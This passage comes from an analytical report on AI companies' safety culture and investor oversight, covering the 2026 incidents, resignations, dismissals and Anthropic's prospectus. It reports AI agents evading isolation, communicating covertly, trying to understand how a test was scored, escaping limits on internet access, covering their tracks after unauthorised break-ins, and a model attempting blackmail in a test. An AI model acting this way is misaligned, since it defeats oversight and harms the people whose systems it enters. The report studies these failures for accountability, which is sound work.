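The German website incident is more troubling because the public learned of it from journalists months later. LBC reports that OpenAI acknowledged a need for more transparency. Without knowing when staff found out, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept the incident quiet or missed it. The European commissioner responsible for technology had the same difficulty when she said companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

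OpenAI said around 1 October that it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its systems. It added that a notice did not mean that anyone's private information had been accessed or a system compromised, KBC reports. A careful company would search old records for incidents that nobody has complained about. But the number of organisations also suggests that OpenAI either missed a lot of activity when it happened or did not tell those affected at the time.

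For each notice, OpenAI could publish the dates of the event, its discovery and the notice itself, without naming the organisations. An investor could then calculate typical delays from over 100 cases, which would be far better evidence than one famous incident.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI let the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Their reports and OpenAI's own came out on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

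METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

OpenAI's decision to invite outsiders who might publish such figures counts in its favour, because a company that wanted to protect its reputation would not have done so. But the figures also make the failure look worse, since 70,000 messages and files gave the company many chances to notice that its agents were not isolated.

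METR's report is titled a "brief" investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Safety culture depends more on what the staff did. An investigator of that culture would ask who approved the test, whether anyone doubted that the agents were properly contained, and what happened to those doubts. The expert panel that reviewed Boeing took 11 months and more than 250 interviews to answer similar questions, and six days would allow only a small fraction of that work.

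The outside investigators also examined only one incident, which evidently does not reveal what happened in the others. On 1 October, the cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites without authorisation, according to The Straits Times.

### Do the pauses show caution or weak prevention?

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, 23 days after that run restarted, the model in training got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a wider pause covering most training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools.

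The Straits Times reports that OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model, because the model was unreliable and frequently ignored instructions. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) says the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests.

When a company in a race pauses, its computers stand idle or do less valuable work while rivals continue, and customers may leave if a model is late. That makes the pauses better evidence of a commitment to safety than any sentence in a safety framework. They show that somebody at OpenAI had the authority to stop important work and used it, which is less worrying than if work there never stopped.

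The opposite reading is that a company with good prevention would have had less need to stop. Both training pauses followed an incident. In September, a model again reached the internet without permission, as one had in the July attack, and the emergency shutdown failed, so the improvements OpenAI made over the summer were not enough.

Both readings are partly right, because stopping after a failure and preventing one are different abilities. OpenAI has shown some willingness to stop but has a poor record of prevention. An investor should give it credit for the pauses without treating them as proof that the problem has been fixed.

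The cancelled release is better evidence of caution than the training pauses, since OpenAI acted before that model reached the public. But a model that ignores instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. On 29 September, it launched another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at a fifth of Astra's price, which reduced the cost of the cancellation but probably didn't eliminate it.

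How a pause ends may reveal more than how long it lasts. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The company therefore judges its own readiness, whereas the owner of the Millstone nuclear plant needed the regulator's permission to restart its reactors. OpenAI could make its decision easier to trust by publishing its conditions for restarting before it knows whether it can meet them, and by asking an outside body to check that they have been met.

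Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Halting the tests was a sensible precaution, since its own breaches had happened in misconfigured tests. But a halt also keeps a company from learning what its models can do, so a long one would be hard to count as caution. An assessor would want to know what Anthropic changed before it started testing again.

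### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's culture

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches, resigned after more than three years. On 3 October he published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Financial Express reports that he had overseen the reports for 12 launches and helped draft OpenAI's safety framework.

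Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening its safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, which become more serious as models become more capable. If people permanently lost control of a future system, the company would have no chance to learn from the mistake. He attributed the method to a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

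Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error could not cause a disaster. He also called for new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. He thought specific rules and new laws would not be enough without a change in culture.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models, Constantin reports. A spokesperson said, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". This is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI never slows down, but it does not address Robinson's deeper objection, because a company that pauses after each failure is still learning by trial and error.

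Robinson is a credible critic because he had to know what each safety report was based on. However, the incidents he cited were already public, so outsiders could judge much of his case for themselves. He described his colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices. Mint, Financial Express and Globes covered his essay, and none reported him claiming that OpenAI had altered his reports or punished him.

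Nuclear power is also a less reassuring model than he suggests. The Davis-Besse plant had layers of protection and years of regulation, but its staff still treated clogged filters as routine maintenance.

His reason for leaving is especially useful to an assessor. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible. US nuclear inspectors look for this problem when they ask whether workers on long overtime keep quiet about faults. A survey that only asked OpenAI's staff whether they feared retaliation would miss people who have no time to object.

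The essay is less useful to an investor choosing between AI companies, because Robinson called incidents like the Hugging Face attack "typical of the industry" and also cited Anthropic's admission that it had disabled some safeguards by mistake. If he is right, OpenAI's culture is dangerous, but not unusually so for the industry.

### Jacob Coxon and the assumption behind the race

Jacob Coxon, a mathematician, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He had moved to Anthropic because he thought it was more cautious, according to The Journal's *Researcher quits leading AI company over fears technology could ‘kill us all’*.

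Coxon said that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives admit this fear only in private. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he was worried about a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He did not claim that current models could cause human extinction.

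He also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

That belief is a good example of what Edgar Schein called a basic assumption. People who share it can take the danger very seriously and still build the technology as quickly as they can. It also fits Anthropic's conduct. In February, when the company dropped its promise to halt development, it argued that less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused alone. The argument may be correct, but it would justify continuing at almost any level of risk as long as a rival seemed worse. An outsider could not have learned of this assumption, which Coxon described in two sentences, from a list of safety procedures.

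Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another researcher there, speaking in a personal capacity, recommended Coxon's posts.

Senior staff would be unlikely to do this at a company that punished dissent, so the response from Anthropic's senior staff is evidence that people there can speak freely about the danger. It does not show that speaking up changes decisions. If everyone at a company can say that the work may be catastrophic, but the company continues it anyway, the company has solved only part of the problem INSAG described.

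The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" is weaker evidence of dissent. The Journal reports that more than 1,000 people in the technology industry, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the appeal to Washington at the end of July. Signing took little courage for Anthropic employees because they were agreeing with their chief executive. A signature from someone whose chief executive opposed the letter would be much more informative. To compare companies, investors would also need to know what share of each company's staff signed.

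### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had all written about AI safety on X in the preceding weeks. Korbak posted on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI models can still be monitored. According to Scripps News, the researchers' open letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a similar account of his own dismissal in 2024.

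On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders replied that the dismissals were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They also said that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement, which does not say what the breach was.

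OpenAI's position is plausible. A company has to control what its staff share with outsiders, including outsiders it trusts, and it may have good reasons not to publish evidence about individuals. Korbak had criticised OpenAI openly before his dismissal, and many colleagues who had done the same kept their jobs. But the three researchers said the company's messages about the dismissals had made other staff less willing to speak, which could be true even if every dismissal was justified.

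The connection with METR makes the case more serious for outsiders, because auditors and embedded evaluators can learn about a company's culture only if employees talk to them. If employees do not know which conversations could get them fired, the careful ones will say very little. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Those contracts could state that staff may answer an assessor's questions without a manager's approval, and that the assessor can review any later disciplinary action against them.

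An outside reviewer could also examine the files on the three dismissals, without publishing them, to see which written rule each person broke and whether anyone had explained it to them. As in Aschenbrenner's case, it would help to compare their treatment with that of uncritical colleagues who had done the same thing.

### How much one resignation should change an outsider's mind

Suppose an investor thinks an AI company is equally likely to have a weak or a strong safety culture. Suppose also that 80% of companies with a weak culture, and 50% of those with a strong one, have at least one employee resign in a given year and criticise the company's approach to safety. After hearing of a critical resignation, the investor should put the probability of a weak culture at

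$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 62\%$$

The increase from 50% to 62% is modest because good companies also lose critics. A year without a critical resignation would be more informative, lowering the probability to 29%, as long as people who leave are free to speak.

The percentages are invented, but they show how easily the conclusion can change. Suppose employees of companies with a weak culture are so afraid, or so tightly bound by contracts, that only 40% of those companies see a critical resignation. Such a resignation would then lower the probability of a weak culture to 44%. OpenAI's old exit agreement could have had this effect. Coxon and Robinson spoke publicly within days of leaving, which counts slightly in favour of the companies they left.

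A critical resignation is also less informative at a larger company. Suppose a strong culture produces one such resignation a year for every 5,000 employees and a weak culture produces two. At a company with 500 employees, at least one resignation in a year would raise the probability of a weak culture from 50% to about 66%. At a company with 5,000, it would raise it only to about 58%, because a company that size would probably have one even with a strong culture.

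Several resignations should count for more than one only if they are independent. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* lists three researchers who left Google DeepMind and another who left Anthropic after Coxon. One widely read post may have encouraged people who were already thinking of leaving. If so, five resignations in a month provide fewer than five independent pieces of evidence about the companies.

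Assessors would also disagree about which departures to count. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February without saying exactly why, though he wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plan to put advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) quotes her fear that advertising would create incentives for the company "to override its own rules", which is a concern about culture, though not about dangerous AI. Two of xAI's co-founders left at about the same time with friendly messages, which could reflect satisfaction or tact.

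OpenAI and Anthropic each had at least one clear critic leave in 2026, so the simple calculation raises the probability of a weak culture by the same amount for both and cannot rank them.

Turnover in particular jobs may be more useful. Gizmodo lists safety leaders who have left OpenAI since 2024, including Jan Leike and Miles Brundage, and notes that the company disbanded another safety team in February 2026. Leaders leave for many reasons, and rivals compete hard for people with these skills. An investor could ask each company how many of its safety staff left in each of the past three years, and compare the rate with that of its other researchers. If a safety team loses people twice as fast as the teams around it, the company should explain why, even if nobody who left has written publicly about it.

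### Whether the ratings anticipated the incidents

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the three highest governance grades of the nine companies it covered. The Straits Times names the same three companies in connection with the incidents. If incidents had affected three of the nine companies at random, the chance of their being the top three would be 1 in 84.

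The companies with the highest grades also build some of the most capable agents, run them more often and test them harder. This explains the link between high grades and accidents much better than the idea that good governance causes accidents. These companies may also be more likely to notice an escape and admit it.

A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. One company runs a million agent tests and has one escape per 100,000 tests. It detects 80% of its ten escapes and reports all eight. Another company runs 50,000 tests and has one escape per 10,000. It detects only a fifth of its five escapes and reports one. The second company reports one-eighth as many escapes as the first, even though its escape rate is ten times as high.

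The reviewers also could not have taken Anthropic's breaches into account, because the institute's evidence ended on 3 June, eight weeks before the company disclosed them. Since ratings depend on what companies have disclosed, a company that delays bad news keeps its grade for longer.

The incidents therefore do not prove that the ratings failed, but they also give investors no reason to trust them as predictions of accidents. A fair comparison would need the number of escapes per million agent runs, with the same definition of an escape and similar monitoring at every company. Anthropic has disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. A rate like this is more useful than a count of incidents, but it mostly makes the company that published it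 look bad until competitors run the same test and publish their results.

It would be more reasonable to expect a governance rating to predict how soon a company tells the people affected, because the company controls that timing once it knows what happened. Testing this requires knowing when each company discovered the incident and when it told those people, and these dates are still unknown for nearly every incident in the table.

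## Investors: company data, prospectuses and shareholder rights

For nearly every incident of 2026, the dates that would show how promptly the company admitted the problem are in its internal records. Investors are better placed than public raters to get such records, because AI companies want their money and listed companies must publish information about themselves. Researchers have tested whether data from ordinary companies reveals anything about their culture, and the results help investors decide what to ask AI developers for.

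### How to read a busy hotline

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports that employees of more than 1,000 listed American companies had sent through internal hotlines. The data came from NAVEX, which sells such systems. The study compared how actively staff used each hotline, judged by the number of reports and the detail in them, with the company's later legal troubles.

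Companies with busier hotlines later faced fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines. In the 2018 version of the study, a company one standard deviation above the average in hotline use had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20% less in settlements. Stubben and Welch argue in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) that a high count reflects managers' efforts to catch problems early. For example, a manager who hears about harassment early can deal with it before the victim hires a lawyer.

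A low number of reports can mean that little is wrong, but Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* points out that employees may instead have decided that reporting is futile. NAVEX's *Whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies* describes leadership teams whose stated goal was zero reports. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling staff that the hotline exists.

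Fear is another explanation, and often a reasonable one. Managers can only punish people whose reports they know about. According to AIWI, people had first reported inside their company in 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021, and in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented.

The study could not show that hotlines prevent lawsuits. A well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, and a company that settles complaints quietly will face fewer lawsuits whether or not it behaves better. The vendor also benefits from the conclusion, and outsiders cannot check the data because it is proprietary. Most importantly, the reports were about problems such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation, so the study provides little evidence on whether engineers report a dangerous product.

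The numbers would also be small at an AI developer. In NAVEX's recent benchmarks, the typical company receives about 1.5 reports a year per 100 employees. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus by the blogger Zvi, gives its headcount as about 5,300. At the typical rate, Anthropic would receive about 80 reports a year. If one in 20 concerned the safety of its models, an investor would see four, and a fall to two the following year could easily be due to chance.

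An investor should therefore ask for other figures along with the count.

| Figure to request | Pattern that suggests trust | Pattern that suggests fear or futility |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports that are anonymous | Many people give their names | Nearly everyone hides their name |
| Reports by team | The teams that test and release models report at least as often as others | Those teams report nothing in the weeks before a release |
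| Outcome and delay | Some reports lead to changes, and people get a reply in time | Almost every report ends in "no action" |
| Complaints to regulators or the press | Few, and most people tried the internal channel first | Many, from people who avoided the internal channel |

### Employee reviews and advertised values

Investors can collect employee reviews without the company's help. In *Tone at the Bottom*, Campbell and Shang (2021) used reviews from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously, to estimate the risk of corporate misconduct. They used software to identify words that were more common in reviews of companies with worse records, and found that these words helped to predict violations. Good Jobs First, whose database of corporate penalties supplied the records, quotes some of these "misconduct words", including "favoritism", "hostile", "discouraging",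 "compliance" and "strict".

The last two words show why the method may not transfer well. Employees of a good nuclear plant might also describe it as strict and full of compliance work. An investor would have to work out which words matter at AI developers, and there are too few of these companies to do that reliably. The research is not only about fraud, because the database includes some workplace safety penalties, but those penalties cover only detected violations. The research also doesn't establish whether a bad culture caused the misconduct or employees were describing misconduct they had already seen.

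A related study, *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction*, found that employees' overall ratings of their companies fell by 0.20 standard deviations during years of financial misconduct. The fall was concentrated among older employees, those in the headquarters' home state, and those more likely to be managers, groups that probably knew more about the misconduct. At an AI developer, perhaps only a team of ten would know about a suppressed test result, and their reviews would barely affect the company's average. They might also hesitate to write one, because a review detailed enough to be useful could identify them.

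In *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales found no detectable relationship between the performance of large American companies and the values they advertised on their websites, such as integrity, innovation and safety. But companies performed better when employees said in a separate survey that managers were honest and that their actions matched their words.

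The study measured financial performance, so it doesn't show that honest managers prevent accidents. The survey also covered companies that had applied for a place on a list of good employers. Success may also make staff think better of their managers. Still, the study gives investors a good reason to ignore a company's published values and ask employees whether managers do what they say.

The study also found that listed companies were less able than private ones to sustain a reputation for integrity among their staff. Anthropic recently became a listed company.

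### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It sold its shares at $83, and they began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors had a little over three weeks to read the 335-page filing, including 93 pages on risks (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

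In its S-1 filing, Anthropic openly warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. It also admits that deciding whether a model is safe to release is a judgement call, and that it may not recognise which capabilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

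The filing says less about how Anthropic behaves when something goes wrong. It describes how the company caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool against about 30 targets in 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the filing also cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do. An investor would still need to know when Anthropic discovered the breaches by its own models.

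IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes the company's acknowledgement that people have raised concerns about catastrophic risk "within our organization". Coverage of the filing does not appear to mention how many people raised concerns through a formal channel, how the company replied, or how many safety staff have left. SEC rules require a company to describe its workforce and any measures it focuses on in managing that workforce, if they are material, but a company that does not track turnover among its safety staff has no turnover figure to disclose.

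Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. This is an advantage over Boeing, which had no such committee before its crashes. But the committee Boeing formed later may have been misled about the company's hotline, so an investor should ask whether Anthropic's two directors ever hear from safety researchers without an executive present.

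The length of the risk section is weak evidence of a safety culture. Companies list every danger they can think of partly to protect themselves, because it is harder to sue over a loss that the prospectus warned about. Anthropic lists its own caution as a risk, warning that its position on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Zvi thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic sound like a normal business.

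Investors should check whether a company describes a problem as a future risk when it has already happened. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed the private data of users of its social network. Its lawyers warned senior executives in a memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and its parent company, Alphabet, kept telling investors that such problems might happen. A federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. Anthropic's prospectus says future models could behave in ways "resembling blackmail", but its published 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 had already described that model attempting blackmail in a fictional test. Anthropic did not hide the result, but an investor who read only the prospectus would think the behaviour was more hypothetical than it is.

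Under securities law, a prospectus is meant to cover what a reasonable investor would want to know, so harm to other people matters mainly if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or lost sales. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else.

### What OpenAI would have to publish

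OpenAI had not published a prospectus by early December 2026. It submitted a confidential draft to the SEC in June and had hoped to list its shares by the end of the year, but postponed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to UDN's *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, which summarises a Financial Times report. It will have to publish the prospectus and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors (AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*). Comparing the drafts could be worthwhile, since they will show how OpenAI changed its account of the summer's incidents as more became public.

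The prospectus will have to cover OpenAI's main risks, significant lawsuits, workforce, directors, executive pay and dealings with insiders. SEC rules do not require a section on safety culture, near misses or internal objections. OpenAI would have to disclose its incidents, or the dispute over the three dismissals, only if they were important enough to affect an investor's decision or if leaving them out would make another statement misleading.

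Listed companies also have to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four business days of deciding that they are material. The rule, as the SEC adopted it in 2023, defines an incident as one that endangers the company's own systems or information. An AI developer whose agents break into somebody else's servers, as in the attack on Hugging Face, probably doesn't have to report it under this rule.

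Listing does give employees one added protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects staff of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, even if they tell only a supervisor. The SEC's main whistleblower programme doesn't protect people who report only internally. An Anthropic researcher who tells her manager that a published safety claim is false may therefore have better protection than she had in October. The Act also requires an anonymous channel for complaints about accounting, but it doesn't require one for complaints about dangerous models.

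A stock market listing also gives a company less power to pressure former staff. Former OpenAI employees needed the company's permission to take part in share sales, whereas former Anthropic employees will be able to sell on the stock market. Most existing holders cannot sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, a period that ends in mid-May 2027. An assessor should be careful when interpreting a wave of resignations that month, since some people will leave because they can afford to.

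### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure that divides power between several classes.

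| Holder | Share class | Power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public investors and others | A | 49.9% of votes on general matters | Yes |
| The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | F | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of three of the seven directors | No |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | Elects and removes the other four directors | No |
| Employees other than the co-founders | E | Votes on a few special matters | No |
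| Mainly large business partners | N | Almost no votes | Yes |

The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. If a safety delay cost shareholders $50 billion, the shareholders could not replace the directors who approved it. This is the best argument for the structure, because a safety team in an ordinary company knows that angry shareholders can eventually remove the people who protect it.

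The same structure prevents investors from stepping in if the company becomes careless. Suppose a pension fund learned that managers were punishing testers who reported bad results. It could sell its shares or complain, but all the public shareholders together could not replace a single director. The company warns in its filing that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*).

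Much therefore depends on the trustees and the founders. Zvi regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. That power could be a useful check by people who understand the technology, or it could let people who own a lot of shares bypass the trust. The Standard reports that Anthropic is also using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, so an executive helps choose some of the directors who supervise executives.

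Delaware's law on benefit corporations gives shareholders unusual rights, including a report at least every two years on how well the company has pursued its public benefit, using standards the board has chosen. Investors could press Anthropic to include a staff survey or the time it takes to answer safety concerns.

Shareholders can also sue if directors fail to balance the interests that the law lists. In a listed company, those who sue need to own only $2 million of shares between them, which was about 0.0002% of Anthropic at the offer price. Winning would be hard, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. People who own no shares cannot bring such a claim, even if a model has injured them.

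### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI's for-profit company is also a public benefit corporation, but a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its whole board. The foundation held about 26% of the shares when the company reorganised in October 2025. Unlike Anthropic's trust, it therefore has more to spend on charitable work when the company's value rises, which gives it a reason to want growth.

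The OpenAI Foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI agreed to this with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and also agreed that directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. Outside officials can therefore enforce the arrangement, which is an advantage over a trust that a company designed for itself. The arrangement's weakness is that most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the agreements took effect, although the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not.

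In 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These events should have tested this committee, but public accounts do not establish whether it ordered any of these steps or managers decided first. If OpenAI published the committee's decisions, investors could see whether it had ever overruled an executive. A committee that has never done so may be supervising excellent managers, or it may have very little influence.

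### Shareholder votes at the large listed developers

Investors in Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can put proposals to a vote at annual meetings. One proposal close to the question of safety culture came in 2021, when Trillium Asset Management, an American investment firm, asked Alphabet for an outside review of its whistleblower policies. This followed Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who said the company had fired her over a critical research paper. Google said she had resigned. Alphabet's board replied that its existing policies protected employees, and the proposal got about a tenth of the votes.

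Later proposals have mostly asked about the effects of AI products or which directors oversee them.

| Company and meeting | Request | Approximate support | The board's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 21% | Its existing and planned reports on responsible AI were enough |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A new board committee on AI | 10% | Existing committees already did this work |
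| Meta, May 2024 | A report on misinformation | 17% | Its policies and reports already covered the subject |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on misinformation | 18% | Its current practices and disclosures were enough |

Some of these results understate support among other shareholders because founders hold many of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, so if he voted against the proposal, the 17% it received was more than two-fifths of everyone else's votes. Founder control explains less of Amazon's result, since Jeff Bezos held only about a tenth of its shares.

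The boards may have been right that their committees already covered AI. Neither another committee nor a report on misinformation would have shown whether engineers felt free to object. A better proposal would ask for figures on internal safety concerns and how companies responded to them, which companies could provide without revealing technical secrets.

Companies can also keep shareholder proposals off the ballot more easily than before. In November 2025 the SEC said it would stop reviewing most companies' reasons for excluding proposals during the coming season of meetings. Under the thresholds the SEC set in 2020, someone who bought $25,000 of Anthropic shares in the offering would have to hold them for a year before submitting a proposal. If those thresholds still apply, most new shareholders will have to wait until the 2028 annual meeting, and the founders can defeat anything they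 propose.

### Whether investors benefit from caution

Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, but an AI accident could also harm people who own no shares. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, and releasing a model a month early would add $15 billion to its value but also create a 1 in 500 chance of an accident that bankrupts the company and does $20 trillion of damage to other people. The shareholders' expected loss from the accident is $3 billion, so their expected gain from releasing early is $12 billion. Other people's expected loss is $40 billion. Making the company pay for the damage would not change the shareholders' incentive much, because the company could not pay more than it was worth.

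A diversified investor may reach a different conclusion. Suppose an index fund has 2% of its money in this company, and the accident would also cut the value of the fund's other shares by 10%. The early release would raise the fund's value by 0.02%, but the expected loss is about 0.024%, so the fund should prefer to wait. The numbers are invented and the margin is small, but the example suggests that large pension and index funds have a better reason to care about safety culture than someone heavily invested in one AI company. Even these funds count only the harm that lowers share prices.

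Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power, with $69.8 billion due within a year, The Tech Portal reports. The amount due within a year is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue, so a long pause would be expensive. But Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, so it could afford to delay a model for several months.

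On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Investors who bought shares after this promise cannot reasonably complain about a delay. The promise will become good evidence of safety culture only when the company loses a lot by keeping it.

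The usual reply is that carelessness is also bad for business because it leads to lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost customers, and some evidence supports this. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Alphabet's settlement shows that hiding a problem from investors can be costly. Boeing lost far more from grounded aircraft and cancelled orders than its directors' insurers paid to settle the shareholder suit.

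Official penalties are a much weaker deterrent. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be about $1 billion for Anthropic, based on the past year's revenue. That is roughly 0.1% of the company's value at the offer price, less than its shares can move in a minute. Customers could do more damage by leaving, but only if they find out about the problem and have a safer supplier to go to.

There is little evidence so far that investors have acted on an AI developer's safety culture. OpenAI had trouble raising money in the autumn of 2026, soon after its incidents, dismissals and resignations, and cut its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, attributes investors' worries to slow sales, large losses and a disappointing new model. Anthropic's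 shares sold above the expected price range even though it also had security breaches and a prominent resignation that year.

Investors study governance. PitchBook (2026), which sells financial data, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the prospectus came out, but the score covered questions such as founder control and whether the trust would keep its status. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that benefit corporation status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. Neither addressed how the company treats an employee who objects to a release.

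Some investors may have asked such questions privately, as large ones often prefer to do. Their best opportunity is before they invest, when a company has the most reason to answer. OpenAI was still trying to raise up to $20 billion in December 2026, and an investor considering a large share of that could require that an independent lawyer read the files on the three dismissals before it invested. Someone who buys the shares on the stock market in 2027 will have to rely on the prospectus.

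## Government purchasing: contract terms and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Unlike someone buying shares on the stock market, a government buying AI can write its questions into the contract. US law gives employees of federal suppliers some protection when they report dangers. But in 2026, the Pentagon used its position as a customer to penalise Anthropic for limiting how its model could be used.

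### Employees who report dangers

The federal law 41 U.S.C. 4712, *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information* (2016), forbids contractors to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish an employee for disclosing certain problems. These include waste and mismanagement of federal money and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the danger exists. Unlike California's SB 53, the law sets no minimum number of casualties.

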